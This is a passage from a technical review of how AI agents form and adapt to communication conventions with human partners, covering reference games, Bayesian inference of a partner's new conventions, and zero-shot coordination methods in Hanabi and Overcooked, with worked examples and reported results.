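Telling a model to use shorter names would be simpler than training it. When Hua and colleagues told models to shorten their descriptions every round, the models did, but most kept changing the words. The names were both short and stable only when the instructions spelled out the whole procedure: take the important words from the last message, add no new ones, and stop when the message can't get any shorter. Hua and colleagues doubt that such detailed instructions would work outside reference games, but the models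 they tested date from 2024, and newer ones may need less guidance.

### Keeping a record of agreed names

In both of these methods, what the model learns about a name stays hidden inside the network. Bingham (2026), in *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data*, proposes keeping an explicit record instead. The person describes tangrams, and the machine matches each description to a figure. It sorts each possible pairing of a phrase with a figure into one of three stores, for pacts that are settled, under negotiation or ruled out.

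To interpret a phrase, the system searches the web for matching pictures and compares their shapes with each tangram. Figures that are similar enough become candidates. What happens next depends on how many there are:

- If there is one candidate, the system settles the phrase on that figure and rules out the others.
- If there are several, it keeps them under negotiation, and later descriptions can eliminate some.
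- If there are none, it rules the phrase out for every figure.

In Bingham's example with four tangrams, "lady facing right diamond head" fits figures A and C, so the system keeps both as candidates. The next description, "pointy feet", fits only A, so the system assigns that phrase to A and can use this to narrow down the earlier one. A person could open the record, see that A and C were both candidates, and correct the system.

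Bingham tested the system on the first thing each speaker said about a figure in recorded games with twelve tangrams. The system ranked the right figure first 41.7% of the time and put it in the top five 83.6% of the time. But the image search sometimes found the target itself, and about 18% of the pictures in a sample were nearly identical to it. After Bingham filtered out suspicious pictures, the scores fell to 29.2% and 67.8%. Human matchers chose correctly 77–80% of the time, and guessing would give 8.3%. Bingham had earlier claimed that the system beat people, having mistaken their 20% error rate for their accuracy, but withdrew the claim.

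In a follow-up a month later, Bingham (2026), in *TRACE*, compared the picture-matching step with six models that score how well a text fits an image. The step scored 44.3%, about the same as the best model's 43.0%. Bingham found no copies of the target among the pictures this time, which is hard to reconcile with the 18% in the earlier sample. The filtered score of 29.2% is therefore the safer estimate.

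These tests provide little evidence about whether keeping a record helps, because they score the interpretation of each description on its own. A system that stored nothing could have scored the same. Bingham notes that the picture search fails on names the partners have already shortened, such as "the sitting one", because their meaning depends on earlier rounds, and these are the names a record should help with most.

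The system also never speaks, so it can't ask which figure the person means. And it can't undo a settled pact, so if it settled "the sitting one" on the wrong figure, it would misunderstand the phrase for the rest of the game.

### Learning the names a person coins

In Vaduguru and colleagues' games, the model speaks and the person can only click on an image. The model learns to shorten its own names, but it can't learn to adopt names the person coins. It also trained with only one simulated listener, whereas developers of game-playing agents often train them with a range of partners.

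Letting the person type wouldn't be enough to fix this. Suppose the person calls one of the photographs "the surfing dog" while the model has been calling it "wave dog". If both names work, the training objective favours the model's name because it is one word shorter. But the person would probably recognise their own name for the photograph faster, and Metzing and Brennan's listeners hesitated when a familiar partner changed an agreed name. An objective that also penalised slow responses from the person could favour "the surfing dog".

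Hua and colleagues' document task comes a little closer, because the model sometimes has to refer to something the user has named. When the model shortens "our official registered dealer sign" to "your sign", it builds on the user's phrase. But it scores higher on the test for cutting words from the phrase, so it would score worse if it kept a longer name the user preferred.

A model can also copy the user's vocabulary when told to. Schaaij (2025), in *Towards Stable and Personalised Profiles for Lexical Alignment in Spoken Human-Agent Dialogue*, describes an experiment by Srivastava and colleagues in which GPT-4 Turbo helped people plan trips. The researchers prompted it either to use words and idioms like the user's or to avoid them, and its wording overlapped with the user's significantly more in the first case. This doesn't show that the model can remember which name belongs to which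 thing.

An older system comes closest to learning a person's own names for things. In *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication*, Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues (2019) had 57 people describe photographs to a model that updated its weights after every turn. Each person saw four similar photographs and described each one six times. The model's accuracy at picking the right photograph rose from 37% to 93%, where guessing would give 25%. A version that didn't learn, given the same messages, stayed just above chance throughout, so the improvement can't have come only from people learning how to talk to the machine.

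After each turn, the model learned which photograph the person had meant. An update then made the person's description more likely for that photograph and strengthened the inference that it didn't refer to the other three. The update also used phrases from the description, such as "two men" and "a bench" from "two men are sitting on a bench", which prepared the model for a shorter version later.

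A model that learns one person's usage can lose some of what it knows about everyone else's. To limit this, the researchers penalised updates that changed how the model would describe unrelated images. Its accuracy on other sets of photographs fell by 2% with the penalty, compared with 10% without it. The penalty serves roughly the same purpose as the two levels of belief in the CHAI model, which let a listener learn a partner's odd usage without expecting it from strangers.

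The experiment was easier than real teamwork in one important way, because the model received the right answer after every turn. The photographs were also hard for this small captioning network to tell apart, while pairs of people were nearly perfect from the start. Some of the gain probably made up for this weakness and had little to do with unusual names. The same weights can produce descriptions as well as interpret them, but the model was only ever the listener with these 57 people, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have used their names as the speaker.

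## How can an agent tell a new convention from a mistake?

When a partner makes an odd move, an agent has to work out why before deciding whether to follow. Suppose a person and an AI are making soup in Overcooked. The person has carried every onion to the pot so far, but now puts one down on the counter between them and walks off. Perhaps they pressed the wrong key, or they like to free their hands before fetching a dish. Or they may be starting to divide the work, with the person fetching the onions and the AI carrying them to the pot.

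If the human left an onion on the counter to start a new division of labour and the AI ignores it, onions pile up there. If the human left it by mistake and the AI starts waiting at the counter for more, the pot stays empty.

### Learning from repetition

Bayes' rule shows how much the AI should learn from one such move. Suppose it starts with a 5% belief that the person has begun a new convention. If they have, they put an onion on the counter 80% of the time. If they haven't, they do it by accident 10% of the time. After one odd move, the belief that there is a convention becomes

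(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.30.

A second odd move takes it to 77% and a third to 96%. Each one multiplies the odds by 8, because the move is eight times as likely under the convention as without it. If the person makes more mistakes, each odd move counts for less:

| Chance of the odd move without a convention | Belief after one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 77% | 96% |
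| 20% | 17% | 46% | 77% |
| 40% | 10% | 17% | 30% |

With the clumsiest of these partners, the AI needs nine odd moves to reach 96%. So the AI should be slower to infer a convention from a beginner's odd moves than from an expert's.

Ordinary moves are evidence too. If the person puts one onion on the counter and carries the next to the pot, the AI's belief falls from 30% to 9%. The starting belief also matters, because someone who has already introduced several shortcuts is more likely to be introducing another. If the AI starts at 20%, a single odd move raises its belief to 67%.

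A 77% belief in the convention gives a 64% chance that the person will use it next time (0.77 × 0.8 + 0.23 × 0.1). In the 6-and-10 game, matching the person's own convention for a single round was worthwhile only above 62.5%. The 64% chance is slightly above that, so with these numbers the AI should start matching after the second odd move.

### Telling a signal from a habit

The calculation treats accidents as independent, which is wrong if the person has misunderstood the game. Someone who thinks onions belong on the counter will put them there every time, and so will someone who just likes putting them there.

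Suppose the AI starts by assigning a 5% probability to a convention, 5% to a habit of this kind and 90% to occasional slips. Someone with the habit puts the onion down 80% of the time, the same as someone using the convention. After three odd moves, the probability of slips has dropped to 2%, but the convention and the habit are at 49% each, and they will stay equal however many more moves of the same sort the AI sees.

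The AI needs a situation in which the convention and the habit would lead the person to act differently. If the onion is meant for the AI, the person has little reason to leave it on the counter while the AI is busy at the far end of the kitchen. Suppose someone using the convention would then leave it there only 10% of the time, while someone with the habit would still do so 80% of the time. If the person carries the onion to the pot instead, the AI's belief in the convention rises to 80% and its belief in the habit falls to 18%. A newcomer to the block-placing game could likewise learn that Bob's misplaced red block was a signal by noticing that its position changed with where the blue block belonged.

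### When the convention isn't on the list

In the examples so far, the AI knew exactly which convention to look for. An agent that doesn't know this can compare its partner with a list of possible partners. *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020) took this approach, using an evolutionary search to create about 310 different Hanabi players. Each player followed an ordered list of 15 rules, such as "discard your oldest card".

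The search sorted the players by two measures: how often they gave a hint when they could, and how much they knew about the cards they played. For each type of player, the researchers then found the partner that scored best with it. An agent that was told its partner's type could use these pairings to score 12.99 on average. A generalist that played the same way with everyone scored 12.25, but an agent that had to estimate the type from its partner's moves scored only 10.37.

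The estimates were poor because partners behaved differently with this agent than with copies of themselves. A player who plays any card that seems safe enough will look cautious after informative hints and reckless after vague ones. A partner's odd move can therefore be a reaction to something the agent did.

*Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad Hoc Partners in Hanabi* (Canaan, Gao and colleagues, 2023), the published version of this work, introduced a Bayesian Meta-Agent. The agent starts by treating every partner policy on its list as equally likely, updates these estimates as it watches its partner, and chooses its response accordingly. Over ten games with the same partner, it outscored a version that never updated its estimates. The reported advantage is for partners from the same population as the policies on the list, which is the easiest case.

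A convention a person has just invented is probably missing from any such list, and Bayes' rule only shifts belief among the candidates on the list. Suppose the list contains policy A, which makes a certain odd move 2% of the time, and policy B, which makes it 1% of the time. After five such moves, an agent that started with equal belief in each is 97% sure that its partner is A, even though A would almost never behave this way.

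One remedy is to add a candidate that stands for "none of the above". If the agent gives this candidate a starting probability of 1% and assumes that such a partner picks at random among 13 possible moves, about the average number in Hanabi, then after five odd moves it will be 94% sure that its partner is neither A nor B. The agent should then stop relying on its list, though it still can't tell what the moves mean.

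In *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination*, Zand, Parker-Holder and Roberts (2022) measured how much worse an agent scores when its partner's policy isn't among the candidates it considers. Their Hanabi agent chose among seven policies by working out which one its partner was probably using. With one of the trained partners, it scored 22.96 when the partner's policy was on the list and 10.44 when it wasn't. Four games of practice with this partner raised the lower score to 14.52. Even the best policy left on the list would have scored only 16.41, so better inference alone couldn't have brought the score back to 22.96.

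With a hand-written bot called Holmesbot, the score fell only from 13.79 to 13.31, probably because similar bots were still on the list. So a new convention that resembles a familiar one should cause less trouble.

Zand and colleagues' agent also removes a policy from the list as soon as the partner makes a move that the policy would almost never make. This is reasonable when the partner is a program that follows a fixed policy, but a person who slips once could cause the agent to remove the right policy.

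### Moves that only make sense as messages

An agent can recognise some odd moves as signals with little or no repetition, because they would make no sense unless they carried a message. *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination* (Hu, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an emergency call to 911 in Oregon. The caller asked for a pizza, and insisted even after the dispatcher said it was the wrong number. The dispatcher realised that the caller couldn't speak freely because someone else was in the room, so the dispatcher sent help and told the responders to turn off their sirens before they arrived.

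Even here, the dispatcher took the first request for a mistake. The caller's insistence showed that the request was deliberate, since someone who had really dialled the wrong number would have hung up.

Hu and colleagues define a self-explaining deviation as a pair of actions by two players who share a known way of playing. The first player must take an action that would almost never occur in this way of playing. Together, the two actions must have a higher expected score than ordinary play. The second player must be able to work out the right response from that first action and the information both players have.

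Their simplest example is a game in which Alice stands on a balcony and Bob stands below, next to a lever. Pulling the lever releases either a trampoline or a tiger. Alice can see which it will be, but Bob can't. Alice decides whether to jump, and then Bob, who sees only what she does, decides whether to pull. If Alice jumps and gets the trampoline, they score a point. If she jumps without it, she dies, and if Bob releases the tiger, it eats him.

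Doing nothing is safe, and neither player can gain by changing their behaviour alone. But Alice would never knowingly jump if there was a tiger, so if she jumps, Bob can conclude that there is a trampoline and pull the lever.

By Bayes' rule, Alice's jump raises Bob's belief in a trampoline from 10%, its frequency in the experiment, to 100%, provided she never jumps by mistake. If she jumped by mistake in 1% of the tiger rounds, his belief would reach only 92%, and with a 10% error rate it would reach 53%. So error rates matter here too, and Bob should rely less on the jump if Alice is careless.

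Hu and colleagues' algorithm, called IMPROVISED, searches for such pairs of actions. For each unusual action *a* by Alice and each response *b* by Bob, it calculates

V(a, b) = E[max(Q(s, a, b), Q(s))].

*s* is what Alice may privately know, Q(s, a, b) is the expected score if both players deviate, and Q(s) is the expected score if they play as usual. E averages over everything Alice might know, given what both players know. The formula takes the larger of the two scores because Alice will deviate only when it helps.

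If Alice jumps and Bob pulls, the value is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The first term is 0 because Alice would stay on the balcony if there were a tiger. If Bob never pulls, the value is 0, so pulling is the best response to a jump. Alice and Bob can do this calculation separately and reach the same answer.

IMPROVISED found this solution in every run. MAPPO and QMIX, two standard methods that train teams by trial and error, mostly produced teams that did nothing. MAPPO found the solution in 2 of 20 runs, and QMIX in none of 24.

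### A finesse in Hanabi

Experienced Hanabi players use a move called a finesse, which departs from the usual conventions in a way that lets their partners work out why. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo take turns in that order, and the red stack has reached 1. Ben has just drawn the red 2, which he can't see, and Cleo holds the red 3.

1. Ana gives Cleo a hint that, by their usual convention, means "play this card". Playing the red 3 now would be an error, because the red 2 has to come first.
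2. Ben can see Cleo's red 3, so Ana's hint looks like a blunder to him. But Ana can see his cards, and her hint would make sense if he had just drawn the red 2. He plays his new card without any hint about it.
3. The card is the red 2. Cleo follows the usual convention and plays the red 3.

Ana used one hint to get two cards played. Only Ben had to work out that something unusual was happening, because the hint had become correct by the time Cleo's turn came.

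Hu and colleagues collected Hanabi positions in which a finesse was possible and the third player would complete it if the first two played their parts. An agent trained to imitate human games carried out a finesse in only one of 1,183 such positions. Adding IMPROVISED raised this to 264 of 1,000, or 269 in a version that maximised the chance of an improvement instead of the expected score. SPARTA, a strong search method that considers changes by only one player at a time, produced finesses in 52.

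In 100 full games, SPARTA made 3 finesses and the two versions of IMPROVISED made 29 and 21, which is still far fewer than expert players make. The version of IMPROVISED that maximises the expected score raised the agent's average from 17.80 to 23.54 out of 25. It made fewer than one finesse every three games, so most of this gain must have come from other deviations that the search found.

Using IMPROVISED with a person would be difficult because it needs exact knowledge of how its teammates play and assumes they run the same algorithm. It also takes 10 to 12 hours to play one full game.

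But an AI can use the same reasoning when a person makes an odd move. It can check whether a competent partner might have made the move on purpose in some situation consistent with everything it knows, and whether that situation calls for a single response. People seem to do something similar when they see a token on a scorpion and open the other boxes.

### Signals with two possible meanings

Many invented signals are ambiguous because two meanings fit equally well. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested language models on a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall and Bob tries to guess which it is. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall. If Bob isn't sure, he can decline to guess and take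 half a point.

"Light on" could mean either animal, and nothing favours one over the other, so a stranger who guesses has an even chance of being right. If Bob will guess from the light, using it is better than removing the wall only if Alice is more than 75% sure that he will read it as she intends. With a stranger, she should therefore give up 5 points to remove the wall.

The models often didn't agree on what the light meant. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that neither meaning had any inherent advantage but still chose "on" for a cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, reasoned that the "natural convention" was "on" for a dog. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy of itself, it paid to remove the wall in only about 5% of games, down from about 75%. Instead, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information.

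Newer models don't reliably do better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, although Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed it more often when they reasoned for longer. A model that so readily finds an arbitrary signal natural might also treat a person's slip as a deliberate signal.

### When to ask

Asking the person, like removing the wall, takes a little effort and can settle whether an action is a new convention or a mistake. Suppose players in the kitchen can talk, a question takes 4 seconds of their time, and a wrong guess in either direction wastes 20 seconds. If the AI doesn't ask, it will act on whichever explanation it finds more likely.

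| Odd moves so far | Belief in a convention | Chance that the AI's best guess is wrong | Expected loss from guessing | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 1.0 seconds | Guess |
| One | 30% | 30% | 5.9 seconds | Ask |
| Two | 77% | 23% | 4.6 seconds | Ask |
| Three | 96% | 4% | 0.7 seconds | Guess |

With the table's values, asking is worthwhile when the AI is between 20% and 80% sure that the odd moves are a convention. If a wrong guess would ruin an hour's work, the AI should ask even after three odd moves. Early questions are worth more than the table shows, because an answer helps in every later round. But the table's values apply only if the person understands the question and can answer it. The 911 dispatcher, for example, asked whether "the other guy" was still there, and the caller could safely answer yes.

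*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied how often language models ask for clarification. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to label each turn in two sets of real chatbot conversations, WildChat and Bing Chat, and in MultiWOZ, a dataset in which a person plays the assistant. The chatbots asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their turns, while their users did so in 6%.

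The human assistants also asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns, so a low rate isn't necessarily a failing. But their users had to correct a misunderstanding in just 3% of turns, compared with 18% for the chatbots' users. The chatbots misunderstood people more often but didn't ask more questions. MultiWOZ covers different tasks, though, so the gap may be partly because the chatbots' users made harder requests. The chatbots also often covered several possibilities at once, with 45% of their turns containing more than the user had asked for, compared with 5% for the human assistants.

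Early failures tended to be followed by more. In WildChat, users signalled a problem in 12% of first turns, such as by correcting the chatbot or rephrasing a request. If they had signalled one in the previous turn, the chance that they would do so again was 30%. The equivalent figures for Bing Chat were 8% and 32%. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as failures compounding, and an unresolved misunderstanding could easily cause another. But some requests are harder than others, which would produce the same pattern even if no failure caused the next, so preventing the first failure may help less than the figures suggest.

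Shaikh and colleagues also built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. Some messages need a clarifying or follow-up question, and others should get a direct answer. The models averaged 23% accuracy, below the 33% expected by chance. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed, but only about 2% of the time when one was. The researchers then trained a small model to predict from a user's message whether problems would follow, and used its predictions to decide when Llama 3.1 should ask a question. This raised Llama's score to 54%.

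The benchmark's standard for when a model needs to ask a question is debatable. Under it, a model should ask for clarification when someone writes "What causes tailbone pain?", though many people would rather have a list of common causes first. The tested models are also from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may ask more. GPT-5.2 asked about the rabbit basket's feet unnecessarily, which suggests that a model also has to learn when not to ask. Every RIFTS task is an opening message, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model would ask about a name or signal that the person introduces mid-task.

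## How do game-playing agents cope with an unfamiliar partner's conventions?

An agent that trains only with copies of itself never has to work out what a stranger's odd move means. The copies develop their conventions together, and training doesn't reward conventions that an outsider could follow. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Hanabi agents that used a hint of "red" or "yellow" to tell a partner that their newest card was playable, a convention no person would immediately understand.

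Such a code can start by chance. Early in training, both copies play almost at random. Suppose one of them plays its newest card slightly more often after a "red" hint than after other hints. "Red" then works a little better than other hints when the newest card is playable, so the other copy starts to use it for that. This makes playing the newest card after "red" safer, so the first copy does it more often. "Blue" would have worked equally well, and another training run may settle on it. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, teams of learning agents from separate training runs scored barely more than zero.

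### Self-play agents in a human's kitchen

Self-play has produced superhuman players of competitive games such as Go. Carroll and colleagues argue that competition hides the harm done by wrong predictions about the other player. If an opponent plays worse than the AI predicts, the AI does better than predicted. If a partner does something the AI didn't predict, both can lose. In one of their examples, the AI chooses a move that would earn the team 8 points if the person made the matching choice, but the person chooses differently and the team earns 1.

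Carroll and colleagues built the simplified version of Overcooked that many researchers now use. They trained some agents by self-play and others in a population of agents that played with each other. They also recorded 12 to 17 games between people in each of five kitchens, trained a network to imitate the players, and trained a third kind of agent to work with this imitation. Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human imitation scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the other two kinds in the remaining kitchens.

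In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one. If the person filled the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for a soup from the top. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they moved as if everybody would walk the same way round, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the human imitation usually followed the person's choice of route when carrying onions, but it took the shorter path when fetching soup, whatever the person did.

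Self-play agents did less badly with real people than with simulated ones. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is because people learned how each agent behaved and worked around it, for example by keeping out of its way when it carried soup. A team can therefore get a decent score even when only the person adapts.

An agent could learn a person's convention during a game by updating its weights, or by keeping a memory of the person's moves and using it to choose its own. Carroll and colleagues' agents did neither. The most flexible of them had learned in advance to respond to several ways of playing, and it had trained with an imitation of a human player that never adapted to it.

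### Avoiding arbitrary conventions

One approach is to train agents that have no private conventions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) does this by making arbitrary choices fail during training.

Suppose two players must each press one of five buttons without talking. Four of the buttons look identical and are worth 10 points if both players press the same one. The fifth is larger and is worth 8 if both press it. In self-play, an agent's copies settle on one of the four identical buttons and score 10. But two agents from separate training runs would pick the same one only a quarter of the time and average 2.5 points.

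Other-Play pairs the agent with a copy whose view of the identical buttons the program has shuffled. Choosing one of the four now earns 2.5 points on average even in training, while the large button still earns 8. The agent learns to press the large button, and so will any other agent trained in this way. In symbols, self-play looks for the policy π that maximises J(π, π), the expected score of two copies. Other-Play maximises

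E[J(π, φ(π))],

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged, and E averages over these relabellings. In Hanabi, φ swaps the colours. "Red means play your newest card" is useless if the partner may be seeing red as blue.

The algorithm needs as input the relabellings that leave the game unchanged. These are easy to specify for Hanabi's colours, but finding them is computationally hard in general, as Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. Their method does not need this input. It trains a series of agents at the same time, each learning to play with the one below it, and achieved competitive results in Hanabi.

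Swapping colours also can't remove a convention that treats all colours alike. Some Other-Play agents use a hint about any colour to tell the partner to discard their fifth card, according to Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*. They also collected scores from earlier papers on the two-player game. Some of these, out of a maximum of 25, are:

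| Agent | With copies of itself | With separately trained agents | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACHA | 22.7 | 1.0 | not reported |
| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | not reported |
| SAD with an added prediction task | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

The first three agents trained by self-play. The agent in the third row also had to predict whether each of its cards was playable. This raised its cross-play score from 3.0 to 21.1, but it still averaged only 9.2 with people, so good cross-play doesn't guarantee good play with people. The two scores with people are rough estimates because they come from a small experiment that used only two decks.

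*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) trains an agent to assume that its partner's past moves came from a fixed base policy, which in the simplest version chooses moves at random. In that version, when the partner hints "this is a 2", the agent infers only that the card is a 2.

Suppose the cards on the table suggest that a certain 2 has a 30% chance of being ready to play. A human partner might give the hint 80% of the time if the card is ready and 20% of the time if it isn't. After the hint, the chance that the card is ready should be

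(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63.

An off-belief agent leaves the chance at 30% because a random partner would be equally likely to give the hint in both cases. The argument for ignoring this information is that a wrong guess about a stranger's meaning can ruin coordination, as *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains.

*Off-Belief Learning* proves that separate training runs with the same base policy arrive at the same way of playing, so two agents trained this way can cooperate even if they have never played together. In Hanabi, these agents scored 20.92 with copies of themselves. Self-play agents with private conventions score about 24, so the conventions add only about three points.

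Researchers can repeat the procedure to regain some of those points. A level 2 agent assumes that a level 1 agent made the past moves, so it can infer more from them, and so on for later levels. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* reports that levels 1, 2 and 4 scored 21.3, 23.4 and 24.2 with copies of themselves. Higher levels also rely more on conventions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) cites a measure of this reliance that rises from 1.6 percentage points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5.

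These methods make an agent easier to understand, but they don't help it understand a convention that a person invents. Suppose a person starts using colour hints to mean "discard your oldest card". In the kitchen example, each onion on the counter multiplied the AI's odds in favour of a new convention by 8. For a level 1 off-belief agent, each colour hint multiplies the odds by 1, because a random player would give the hint equally often whatever the oldest card was. Repeating the hint therefore doesn't change the agent's belief. Higher-level agents do infer meaning from moves, but only the meaning the previous level would have intended.

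Other-Play allows an agent to learn from its partner's habits, but the agent gets no practice at noticing a different convention, because its partner in training always follows the agent's own policy, apart from the swapped colours. Both kinds of agent learn what moves mean before the game starts.

### Training with many partners

An agent can instead train with partners who have different conventions, in the hope that a person will resemble one of them. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced a simple version called Fictitious Co-Play. This method trains a pool of self-play agents separately, saving copies of each at several stages of training, and then trains a new agent to play as well as possible with the whole pool. The self-play agents develop different conventions because they train separately, and the early copies serve as less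 skilled partners.

In Overcooked, this agent scored significantly higher with people than did agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with an imitation of human players. People also strongly preferred it. So training with a varied pool of partners can work better than training with an imitation of people, and it requires no recordings of human games.

But the pool contains only partners that try to maximise the score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where players can make soup from onions or tomatoes. Tomato soup takes many extra steps, so every agent in the pool makes onion soup. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the Fictitious Co-Play agent ruins it. Adding agents that prefer tomatoes to the pool would fix this, but only if the developer anticipates that preference. Zand and colleagues' Hanabi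 agent similarly lost points when its partner's policy wasn't on its list.

A pool can also look more varied than it is. Two agents may walk to the pot by different paths but divide the work in the same way, so that either could replace the other. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, therefore count two conventions as different only if agents using them play badly together. Their method, CoMeDi, builds up a pool one convention at a time. To add a new policy πₙ, it minimises

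L(πₙ) = −J(πₙ, πₙ) + αJ(πₙ, π\*) − βJₘ(πₙ, π\*).

J is the expected score of a pair, and π\* is the policy already in the pool that works best with the new one. The first term rewards the new policy for playing well with a copy of itself. The second penalises it for playing well with π\*, and α sets the size of that penalty. The third rewards good play in mixed games, explained below, and β sets its weight.

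Suppose the pool contains one agent, which walks clockwise round the kitchen. Leaving out the third term and setting α to 1, two candidates might compare like this:

| Candidate | Score with its own copy | Score with the clockwise agent | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwise by a slightly different path | 10 | 9 | −10 + 9 = −1 |
| Anticlockwise | 9 | 2 | −9 + 2 = −7 |

The anticlockwise candidate has the lower loss, so CoMeDi prefers it, although it scores slightly worse with its own copy.

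The second term on its own rewards a policy for sabotaging the game whenever it meets a stranger, because sabotage lowers its score with π\*. The policy might start each game by putting a plate in an odd place. If the partner picks the plate up, the policy treats it as a copy of itself and cooperates; otherwise, it stops working. Sarkar and colleagues call this a handshake, and it makes two nearly identical conventions look incompatible.

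Mixed games remove the incentive to give up after a failed handshake. For a random length of time, the program mixes moves from games with a copy of the policy and games with π\*. Then, without warning, the policy plays the rest of the game with a copy, and only that part counts towards Jₘ. A policy that gives up loses points because it may be about to play with a copy.

Sarkar and colleagues tested this in a small game where two players on a line of five spaces score by landing on the same one. Without the correction (β = 0), the second policy stepped off the line in 16% of its games with the first policy, ending those games with a large penalty. With β at 0.5, it never stepped off and played perfectly with a copy of itself. With β at 1, it followed the same path as the first policy in 24% of games, so too much correction makes the pool less varied.

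For Overcooked, they trained a final agent to play well with itself and to imitate all eight conventions in the pool. Twenty-five people played with it and with three other agents in the ring-shaped kitchen:

| Partner | Average score |
|---|---|
| CoMeDi agent | 3.68 |
| Expert human | 3.25 |
| Agent trained without mixed games | 2.48 |
| Agent whose pool varied only in its moves | 2.24 |
| Self-play agent | 2.08 |

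The CoMeDi agent learned all its responses before the game, and Sarkar and colleagues leave the use of a player's history to future work. One player wrote that the agent "adapted to my moves like he can see into the future", but it was probably recognising a situation from one of its eight conventions.

Twenty of the 25 players mostly matched the first of these conventions, which was also the plain self-play agent's. Yet the self-play agent had the lowest score. No player stuck to one convention throughout, so much of the CoMeDi agent's advantage may have come from coping when people departed from their usual one. These observations come only from games with the CoMeDi agent, though, and people may have adapted to it.

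### Learning a partner's skill during the game

A more recent agent does learn something about its partner within a game. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained it with partners saved at early, middle and late stages of training, like the Fictitious Co-Play pool, but they also varied the kitchens. The agent has a memory of the current game, and during training it also had to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later. Because the kitchen's next state depends partly on the partner's next move, this task encouraged the agent to keep track of the partner.

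Seventy-three people played one short game with each of six agents, in random order, in two kitchens. The new agent scored significantly higher than all the others, including Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi, and people rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating. It had never trained in either kitchen, although most of the other agents had trained in the kitchens where they were tested.

Zhang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict from the agent's memory whether a simulated partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and that the classifier became more accurate as the game went on. The agent also adjusted its play to the partner's skill. When it was carrying the last onion for one of two pots, it tended to use the nearer pot if the partner was skilled and could be expected to finish the other. With a less skilled partner, it made sure that at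 least one soup got started.

When the agent played with people, its estimates of their skill only loosely matched the experience they reported. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that its memory captures broad skill, not what a particular partner intends. So the agent might learn that a person who puts an onion on the counter is a beginner, but there is no evidence that it could learn the onion is meant for the agent.

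The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that a more varied pool is always better. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the agents in each pool acted in the same situations, with 0 meaning identical behaviour. In the ring-shaped kitchen, their own pool scored 0.245 and CoMeDi's 0.456, yet their agent did better with people. Sarkar and colleagues would object that such a measure counts trivial differences between moves. Zhang and colleagues' agent had also practised in many more kitchens. The comparison doesn't show which of these explains the result.

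### Separating the task from the partner

*On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) presents an agent that keeps what it knows about a task separate from what it knows about each partner, just as people don't relearn the rules of basketball when they get a new teammate.

Its network has one task module, shared by all partners, and a small module for each partner. In a situation *s*, the task module gives every action *a* a probability g(a | s). It also passes a summary of the situation, *z*, to the module for partner *i*, which gives the actions its own probabilities hᵢ(a | z). The agent multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

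πᵢ(a | s) = g(a | s) × hᵢ(a | z) / Zᵢ.

Suppose both players choose one of four options and score only if they choose the same good one. Options 2 and 4 are good, and this partner has usually chosen 4.

| Option | Task module | Partner module | Product | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 14% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 86% |

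With a new partner, the agent keeps the task module and starts a fresh partner module. The task module already rules out options 1 and 3, so the agent only has to learn whether this partner prefers 2 or 4.

Multiplying the modules doesn't by itself ensure that each learns the right thing. The task module could absorb one partner's preference for option 2 and leave the other partners' modules to correct it. So Shih and colleagues add a penalty during training:

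D(s) = Σₐ | g(a | s) − (1/n) Σᵢ πᵢ(a | s) |.

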